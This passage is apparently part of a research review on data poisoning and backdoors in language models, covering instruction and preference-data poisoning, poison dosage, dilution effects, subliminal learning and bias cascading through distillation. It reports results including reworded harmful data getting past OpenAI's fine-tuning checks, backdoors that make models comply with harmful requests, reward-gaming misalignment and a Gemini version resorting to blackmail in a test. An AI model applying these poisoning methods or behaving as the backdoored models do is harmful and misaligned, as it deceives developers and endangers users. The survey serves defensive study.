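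Longer responses were harder to poison. When the content was a particular word that appeared once, the success rate fell from 33.7 per cent for 100-word responses to 26.0 per cent for 500 words and 11.4 per cent for 1,000. The difficulty of writing longer texts can't be the whole explanation, because the position of the poisoned content also mattered. Sun and colleagues kept the task and the 1,000-word length the same but specified where the poisoned responses should mention the chosen year. Success on Qwen-2-7B rose from 13.2 per cent to 45.6 per cent when the year had to appear near the beginning, and to 32.2 per cent when it had to appear near the end. A consistent position seems to be easier to learn than one that changes from response to response.

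The models sometimes learned a rule instead of memorising words. The poisoned examples for the "any year" version contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of them not in those examples. With people's names, the models mainly repeated the two or three they had seen, and the category attack succeeded only 12.7 per cent of the time.

### Why the choice of loss weakened the attack

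In these experiments the developer computed the loss only on the response, as in the fine-tuning formula given earlier. When Sun and colleagues computed it on the instruction as well, the average success rate on three models fell from 38.6 to 17.7 per cent.

Including the instruction in the training loss may weaken poisoning by diluting the signal from the poisoned response. Suppose an example has a 300-token instruction with no poison in it and a 100-token response. If the loss is averaged over the response alone, each response token gets 1/100 of the weight. If the average includes the instruction, each response token gets 1/400, and three-quarters of the weight goes to the clean instruction. Training then moves the model's parameters less in the attacker's direction.

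The attack's success rate fell from 37.1 to 4.4 per cent on Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5 to 26.3 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. This change to the loss also dilutes the clean responses, so a developer who uses it as a defence should check that the model still learns the intended task.

Training all of the model's weights instead of a small adapter reduced the attack's success rate even more, from 43.1 to 4.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues again point to dilution, but the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was also ten times higher in the adapter runs. That may account for part of the gap. In the experiment with the film character's name, Wan and colleagues cut the success rate to 29.9 per cent just by reducing the learning rate tenfold.

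Several features of the *PoisonForge* design favour the attacker. The target tasks were all creative writing, where almost any content can fit. Success averaged 38.8 per cent for poems, but 22.0 per cent when the model had to expand a summary into a story and 12.3 per cent when it had to build a story around given facts. A discharge letter constrains the writer at least as much. Training lasted six epochs, so the model saw each poisoned example six times. The clean data contained no examples of the target task, whereas a hospital that wants its assistant to write letters would probably include some clean examples.

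### Reversed verdicts and the reward model

Poisoned preference data works through comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is the one that predicts people's verdicts. Its loss on one record is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-}), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $r^{+}$ is the score of the response labeled as better, $r^{-}$ is the score of the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between them into a probability. Suppose the model scores a safe answer 2 points above a dangerous one. It then assigns a probability of 0.88 to the label "safe is better", and the loss is 0.13. If an attacker reverses the label, the loss rises to 2.13, and the record changes the scores about seven times as strongly as it would have with the original label.

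Reversing a few verdicts at random has little effect. If an attacker randomly reverses 5 per cent of verdicts among otherwise similar records, the best-fitting reward model will still favour the safe answer with 95 per cent probability. A trigger makes the reversals more effective because the model can use it to distinguish the reversed records from the unaltered ones.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added such a trigger to some of the prompts in a public dataset where people had marked the less harmful of two responses, and reversed the verdicts for those prompts. With 212 records (0.5 per cent) poisoned, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the safer response 42.5 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73.3 per cent. A 13-billion-parameter model fell from 76.3 to 45.1 per cent. Accuracy without the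 trigger stayed at about 75 per cent for both models.

Corrupting the assistant itself took much more poisoned data. The developer trains it with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the assistant writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The attacker can't supply a dangerous response at this stage, so the corrupted reward model can reward one only if the assistant writes it. PPO also penalises the assistant if its responses become too different from those it would have given before this training.

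Rando and Tramèr found that about 5 per cent of the records had to be poisoned before the backdoor reached the assistant, a share they thought was probably impractical for a real attacker. Three per cent was enough if the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic, or if PPO ran for two epochs, but the backdoor was then weaker or narrower. At 5 per cent, the trigger produced harmful answers even on topics the attacker had never poisoned. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the verdicts and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the PPO stage.

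### Training directly on preferences

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. The loss has the same form, but the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is now

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the assistant gives the response now, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training began, and $\beta$ is a constant. A reversed verdict therefore acts on the assistant's own probabilities, with no reward model in between. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, compared with at least 4 per cent for methods based on PPO.

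In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on 22 models. In one attack, they poisoned 3 per cent of the preference pairs by adding a trigger to the prompt and rewriting the preferred response to mention a target, which was a company, a politician or a political issue. They then measured how much more often the poisoned model, given the trigger, mentioned the target than a clean model did. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The increase could also vary widely by target within one model, with Llama-3-8B mentioning Donald Trump 86.1 points more often but Tesla only 5.6 points more.

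The trigger accounts for some of this variation. With other trigger phrases, the increase for Tesla on Llama-3-8B exceeded 90 points. Triggers that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work better, which is expected if the model has to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. The effect also grew disproportionately with the dose. According to the researchers' fitted curve for Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison made Llama-3-8B mention the company about four times as often.

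In their other attack, Fu and colleagues reversed the verdicts in 5 per cent of the pairs to make models worse in a chosen respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness fell sharply on every model, but honesty hardly changed on most. They also tested a version that stated the current year in each prompt and poisoned only the pairs dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and 27 when it gave 2024. The score was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year had appeared in training. The model had learned a trigger close to "2024 or later", so searching the training data for the exact triggers would have missed some of the conditions that set off the backdoor.

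Poisoning through DPO doesn't always work well. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned, but the attack succeeded in only 30 per cent of cases on a Pythia model and 7 per cent on a Qwen model. This is possibly because DPO rewards a wider gap between the two responses, which can occur without the attacker's response becoming likely. If the probability of the attacker's response falls from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent while that of the other falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the attacker's response becomes nine times as likely as the other but is still rare. The low rates also fit the large differences between models in *PoisonBench*.

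Researchers have also studied in theory which verdicts an attacker should reverse. In the reward-model example, the reversal raised the loss from 0.13 to 2.13. That change equals the 2-point gap between the scores, and the same relationship holds for any pair. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses a related fact about a simplified form of DPO, in which reversing one verdict changes the slope of the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect before training starts. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly looks for the fewest reversals that would produce a given reward model. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier work proved that attackers who add new records instead of reversing existing ones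 may need a large number of them.

### Poison in more than one stage

Preference training usually comes after instruction tuning, so clean preference data might undo poison from the earlier stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 90 of the 24,500 instruction-tuning examples, or 2 per cent of those that teach refusal. The models then gave harmful answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, brought that rate close to zero.

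The backdoor returned when the preference (DPO) data was poisoned too. On the smallest model, poisoning 2 per cent of the preference pairs was enough for complete success when only the DPO data was poisoned. When the instruction data already contained about 23 poisoned examples, poisoning 1 per cent or less of the pairs was almost as effective.

The combination mattered even more with PPO. Poisoning 5 per cent of the preference data had no meaningful effect alone, but it revived a backdoor from the earlier stage. This is probably because the poisoned instruction data had taught the assistant to write harmful responses to the trigger, which the corrupted reward model could then reward. This may also partly explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded at 5 per cent, since they too put poisoned conversations into the earlier stage. They say their attack works without this step, but Sanderson and colleagues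 found that it didn't on a different model.

### Votes from ordinary users

Access to both datasets is a lot to assume of an attacker. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. This user can't write the response, so the model has to produce the false statement. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. The choice is random because the attacker can't upvote a falsehood the model never produces, and upvoting one it always produces would change the model little.

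Hillel and colleagues first inserted false statements directly into the training data to find out how much preference training can change a model's factual claims. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 records, 10 per cent of them poisoned, using a method that learns from single votes instead of pairs. The model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of open ones, while its score on a short general-knowledge test fell from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. They then showed that votes alone could also implant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

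Ten per cent of the feedback was only 200 votes in this experiment, but it would be far more on a service with millions of users.

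## How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

A large dataset is harder to poison than a small one only if an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share, and that adding clean data sometimes makes an attack stronger.

### From a percentage to a number

Studies of poisoned pre-training data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. At 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have to plant 12 million tokens to poison the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

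Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's data, that is

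$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data, a share about 22 times as large, but the attack was about equally effective.

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, describes such backdoors as simple ones for low-stakes behaviour. The researchers did not determine whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

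### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data combined harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and scattered the poisoned examples randomly among them. They trained the model on each example once and repeated each setting five times.

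The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset has less and less effect. According to the formula, an attacker who wants 80 per cent success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3 per cent) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.03 per cent).

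There is little reason to trust the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Their formula for a second model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, predicts 80 per cent success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed more.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. One attack again made the model comply with harmful requests, but it needed more poisoned examples than on Llama. Outsiders can't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. The other attack made the model answer in German after a trigger. Its success rate passed 80 per cent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

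The researchers also checked that the trigger was responsible for the harmful answers. Without it, the Llama models still refused nearly all harmful requests, and they usually refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced it. Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the attack. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples lowered the original Llama model's score on 100 easy science questions from 95 per cent to 50, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones lowered it only to 75.

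For every poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. A dataset with 50 poisoned examples therefore also had 50 such refusals, and only the harmless instructions grew a hundredfold. The experiment shows that unrelated examples barely dilute the poison, but not what would happen with no refusals or with the thousands that a developer's safety data could easily contain. The German experiment partly addresses this, because its clean examples were ordinary questions like the poisoned ones, and a hundred times more of them made little difference.

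The order of the data mattered more. When the harmful requests, poisoned and clean, came at the beginning, the harmless examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When they came at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well, but only if the learning rate stayed constant. Developers often reduce the learning rate as training goes on, and when Souly and colleagues did this, the last examples changed the model too little to plant the backdoor. Oddly, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, and the researchers say they have no good explanation.

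The learning rate also changed the number of examples needed. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the German attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 per cent success at the lowest learning rate tested, and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. A hundredfold increase in clean data had a much smaller effect. Any figure for how many examples an attack needs therefore applies only to particular training settings.

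*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model that screens conversations for harmful content. A small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clean data did little to stop these attacks. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that an attack can even depend on clean data to work. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience based on the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

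In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 600 requests to name a bird. Every request began with the same user's name, and every answer was an archaic bird name from a book published in 1838. They then asked the model general questions. When the questions began with that user's name, 8.1 per cent of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. They repeated the training with 20,000 clean examples added, in which other users made the same request and received bird names still in use. The figure rose to 71.9 per cent for the first user and stayed low for everyone else. The true figures may be lower, because another language model did the counting and the researchers found that it counted answers too readily.

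A second experiment used behaviour that would worry a developer. In the poisoned examples, the assistant games the criterion for grading its work instead of doing the task properly, and its standing instructions say that only passing the grading matters. The clean examples are the original model's answers to similar tasks, with ordinary instructions. Each training set had 970 examples. After training, the researchers asked questions unrelated to grading, and another model judged whether the answers were misaligned, meaning broadly at odds with how an assistant should behave.

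With all 970 examples poisoned, 6.7 per cent of answers were misaligned when the model had the grading instructions, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. With only 20 per cent poisoned, the rate was 15.7 per cent, more than twice as high. With ordinary instructions, the model trained on the 20 per cent mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5 per cent of the time, so a test without the grading instructions would have missed the change. The researchers used the highest rate from each training run, which makes all the trained models look somewhat worse than they were at the end of training.

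Adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples usually lengthens training, and the extra training might explain the stronger effect. It can't explain the misalignment result, because all those runs had the same number of steps. Clarke and colleagues tested the explanation directly in another experiment, which taught a model to answer one user in German. The poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, written by a copy of the model that had been told to speak German. Training on these lists alone produced no German answers, but adding 100,000 ordinary lists for other users raised the rate to 72 per cent. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixed run left the rate at zero. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4 per cent.

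The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones to strengthen the attack. When the researchers replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions and answers, the German output disappeared. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 9.7 per cent with general instructions and 6.0 per cent with mathematics problems, no higher than with the poisoned examples alone.

### Why contrast helps

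In the poisoned bird examples, the user's name and the request for a bird always appear together. The model can fit the data by giving archaic answers to anyone who asks for a bird, ignoring the name. A general question from the same user then doesn't trigger the archaic behavior, because it doesn't mention birds. Once the data includes other users who ask for a bird and get a modern bird name, only the user's name can account for the archaic answers.

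Clarke and colleagues turn this into a calculation with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let $u$ be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and $v$ the part it attributes to the trigger. If the clean examples are identical to the poisoned ones apart from the trigger and the behaviour, the calculation amounts to choosing $u$ and $v$ to minimise

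$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + n_c u^2 + a u^2 + c v^2$$

The first term covers the $n_p$ poisoned examples, where task and trigger together should produce the whole behaviour, so $u+v=1$. The second covers the $n_c$ clean examples, where the task alone should produce none of it. The last two terms penalise changes from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. They reason that the task shapes the whole request and response, so a slight change in its coefficient is enough to alter the output, while the trigger is only a name, so its coefficient must change more.

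Setting the slopes with respect to $u$ and $v$ to zero gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

The test questions contain the trigger but not the task, so $v$ is the share of the behaviour they bring out. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task ($u$) | Attributed to the trigger ($v$) |
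|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With no clean data, the model ties nearly all of the behaviour to the task, because that is the easier way to fit the examples. Clean examples make that fit harder, and the behaviour becomes tied to the trigger instead. If the clean data only partly resembles the poisoned data, $n_c$ has less effect. Clarke and colleagues' formula multiplies it by a similarity between 0 and 1. At a similarity of 0.1, 100,000 clean examples bring $v$ to 0.69, and at zero $v$ stays at 0.03 however much clean data the developer adds.

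The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison, since $v$ never exceeds $1/(1+c/n_p)$. The experimental results are consistent with this, but the share of answers in German rose more abruptly than the formula predicts. With 100,000 clean number lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German, 500 produced it in 18 per cent of answers, and 1,500 in 70 per cent. The formula, with the same constants as in the table, gives 21, 25 and 50 per cent.

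The formula fails more seriously when there is no clean data. In that case, $v$ should stay close to zero no matter how much poison there is. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and 200,000 were enough for complete success. The formula also leaves out the optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes. When the researchers switched from the usual optimiser to a simpler one, the German backdoor didn't form even with clean data.

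Clarke and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with those of Souly and colleagues than they first appear. With 1,500 poisoned lists, peak success stayed between 42 and 62 per cent up to 400,000 clean lists, which fits the idea that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists, large amounts of clean data weakened the attack. Success peaked at 10 and 24 per cent in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0 and 2 per cent with 200,000, when most batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each weight change) contained no poison. Souly and colleagues saw a different problem in pre-training, where each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into a batch, possibly because the model took fewer steps on poisoned data.

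The two studies also needed very different numbers of poisoned examples to teach a similar behaviour. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to answer in German from 50 to 90 examples, while Qwen3-8B needed about 500. The models and settings differ, but the most obvious reason for the gap is that GPT-3.5-Turbo's examples contained German answers and Qwen3-8B's contained only numbers.

The evidence for the dilution effect comes from two small language models and an image classifier, all trained on poisoned data the researchers built. Nearly all the language-model runs trained only an adapter. The size of the effect is also uncertain. With one mixture of poisoned and clean lists, the German rate averaged 59 per cent in the first set of runs and 37 per cent in a second set with new data and a slightly different training setting.

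Even so, the effect means that fine-tuning a spare model on a suspect batch alone could miss a backdoor. If a hospital tests a vendor's discharge letters this way, the model might behave normally, and the backdoor might form only when the hospital mixes the batch with its own clean letters.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. In one attack the poisoned examples complied with harmful requests, in another they criticised Joe Biden, and in a third they contained insecure code whenever the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 and measured how much fine-tuning raised the score.

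Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. If Bowen and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, their regression implies that a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on criticism of Biden. The difference for insecure code was about 0.06, which could be chance. One series, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend on the first two attacks. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually easy to poison, rather than its larger versions being unusually robust.

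Sun and colleagues, whose attack put ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success across their twelve models. This conflicts with Bowen and colleagues' result partly because the two teams compared different sets of models. Bowen and colleagues' regression gives each series its own baseline, so their trend comes from comparing models within a series. Within each series, Sun and colleagues' results look fairly similar to that trend. The average success rate for Qwen-2 rose with size up to 14 billion parameters and then slipped at 32 billion. It also rose for Qwen-3 and fell slightly for Gemma-2. But models of about the same size from different developers, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, could have very different success rates. With only twelve models, such differences can easily hide a moderate effect of size.

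The two teams also measured different things. Sun and colleagues only checked whether the attacker's content appeared in the output, which even a small model can produce. Bowen and colleagues scored responses to harmful requests higher when they were specific and convincing. A larger model can score higher because it writes better answers, even if the poison has made it no more likely to comply. That attack also worked by undoing safety training, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. If so, their result wouldn't apply to an attack that adds a country's name to a poem.

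Older evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is also mixed. When Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat a name as praise, a model with 770 million parameters misjudged about 40 per cent of negative texts containing the name, and models with 3 and 11 billion misjudged nearly all of them. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected when Wan and colleagues tried to disrupt any task.

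Model size plausibly has some effect, because larger models tend to learn more from each example, and this should include poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' pre-training runs are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because their larger models also saw more clean text, which may have cancelled out the effect of size. In a test that poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text, larger models were easier to poison, according to a news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026).

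Bowen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, whose size OpenAI has not published. OpenAI's checks blocked their first harmful dataset but accepted a reworded version in which 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Fine-tuning on this version reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from 94 per cent to 4 per cent on harmful requests phrased in the same way as the poisoned examples.

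## Can harmless-looking training data carry a harmful trait?

Someone could read every example in a dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it. The number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contained no German, yet training on them helped make a model answer one user in German. Other researchers have passed preferences and biases to models through short answers to everyday questions and correct solutions to chemistry problems.

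### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Those number lists are an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell a teacher model to love owls. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the results, and the student came to prefer owls too. Harmful traits can spread the same way. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

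The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why. In a simplified version, both models start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step $\varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction that most steeply lowers its loss on the trait, such as loving owls. The matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the number lists change with the weights, so the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$. If the student takes a gradient step to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by

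$$\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The student's step can't point away from the teacher's, and unless the product is zero, it makes the student love owls slightly more. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the inputs are about. A small network can even learn to classify handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on random noise. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix is different and the guarantee disappears.

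The argument does not establish how large the effect will be, and in language models the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student's training examples included a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Before training, the student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourites. After training, the figure was 97.9 per cent with the ChatGPT system prompt, 13.0 per cent with no system prompt, and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default system prompt.

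The wolf rate also depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated a change the adapter can make to the weights. In runs that used Qwen's default prompt throughout, the rate was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, rose to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, and fell to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of adapter training. That conclusion may be too broad, because some of the most reliable results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains by an undisclosed method.

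According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the student learns a shift in its activations, the internal values a model computes while processing text. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations in a roughly constant direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift in the teacher but left the instruction in place, the numbers it generated no longer passed on the preference. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar shift, and cancelling that shift removed more than half of the learned behaviour. The shift affects a model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model, which would explain why a different model doesn't pick up the trait.

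This account also predicts which traits will pass to students. For 4 of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, including rabbits and frogs, adding the shift directly never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. Like Clarke and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found that the effect depends on the optimiser. It did not appear with plain gradient descent, the method assumed in the mathematical argument, because a few weights with very large gradients obscured the signal.

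Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animal without using a teacher model. They trained the models on random numbers and left selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those built with the same recipe but different random starting points. The trait is therefore not a coded message in the numbers, and a reviewer can't learn a list of suspicious numbers to look for.

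An attacker could use subliminal learning by publishing data written by a copy of a popular open model. The attacker would need to know which model the victim will train, and the victim would have to train an adapter of a suitable rank and keep a similar system prompt. A hospital that changed the system prompt after training might unknowingly remove the effect.

### A preference that survives rewriting

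In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified subliminal learning so that the teacher and student could be different models. They took the 52,000 everyday instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, and told a teacher model to answer them concisely while feeling positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. Another model then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer in which it detected the sentiment even once. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

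They trained several students on this data and asked each one 50 variations of a request to name its favourite leader, country or religion. The table shows how often two of the students named the target after training on answers written by Gemma-3-12B. Students trained on similar data from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never did. For the first column of results, the researchers removed a random 10 per cent of the examples as a comparison. For the second, a filtering model read a full description of the attack and its target, then removed examples. For the third, a model reworded every answer.

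| Student | Target | Random removal (%) | Informed filter (%) | Rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ronald Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
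| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The average falls from 58 per cent to 51 per cent with the informed filter and to 36 per cent with rewording. Draganov and colleagues call both reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter but understates the effect of rewording. Still, a student trained on entirely reworded data names Reagan a quarter of the time, so it learned something that the rewording didn't remove.

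The preference also passed to models from other developers, but unevenly. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 per cent of answers and Catholicism in 12 per cent, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6 per cent and Catholicism in 38 per cent. An attacker couldn't be sure in advance that a preference for a given target would pass to a given model.

Nobody has identified what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pre-training between certain subjects and subtle patterns of wording. For example, some of the answers the informed filter removed from the pro-British data used British vocabulary. Open-ended instructions, which leave the teacher more freedom over wording, worked much better than moderately open ones. The student named Catholicism more than half the time with 5,000 open-ended instructions, and less than 20 per cent of the time with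 5,000 moderately open ones. But a teacher with a shift added to its activations, as in Blank and colleagues' account, produced weaker results in most settings even though its answers praised the target openly, which the researchers say they find confusing.

This attack needs far more poisoned data than attacks that work with a few dozen examples. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and success depended on the poisoned share. The attack was as strong with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the student model favour Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned a certain politician, but half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. A freelancer who writes 50 of a hospital's examples couldn't do this. The attacker would have to publish the whole dataset or control the teacher model that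 writes it. The experiments tested only stated preferences, so it is unknown whether something as specific as a wrong drug dose could pass on this way.

Similar inheritance happens by accident in commercial development. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the teacher model that had written its fine-tuning responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Perhaps the remaining examples were enough to pass on the traits, while the new responses taught the student to behave differently. Open models show the same pattern. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe an experiment by Conmy in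 which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed between models even after filtering.

### Students that exaggerate a teacher's bias

Distillation can also pass on unwanted content that is visible but looks like a helpful remark, so a reviewer might not question it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter teacher on 10,000 examples, some with answers that recommended a fictional shop. The teacher then wrote 5,000 answers to train a 2-billion-parameter student.

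In one version, the attacker poisoned 50 examples spread across many tasks to make the advertisement appear as widely as possible. On the tasks used for distillation, the teacher advertised the shop in 69.2 per cent of answers and the student in 73.6 per cent. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher did so in 5.6 per cent of answers and the student in 33.4 per cent.

The share of advertisements in the training data helps to explain that jump. The teacher's data contained 50 advertisements in 10,000 examples. If the teacher put one in 69.2 per cent of the answers it wrote for the student, the student's data contained about 3,460 in 5,000, spread over ten tasks. Such data could plausibly teach the student to include advertising in its answer to any question. Similarly, Wan and colleagues' attack reached new tasks only when they spread the poison over many training tasks.

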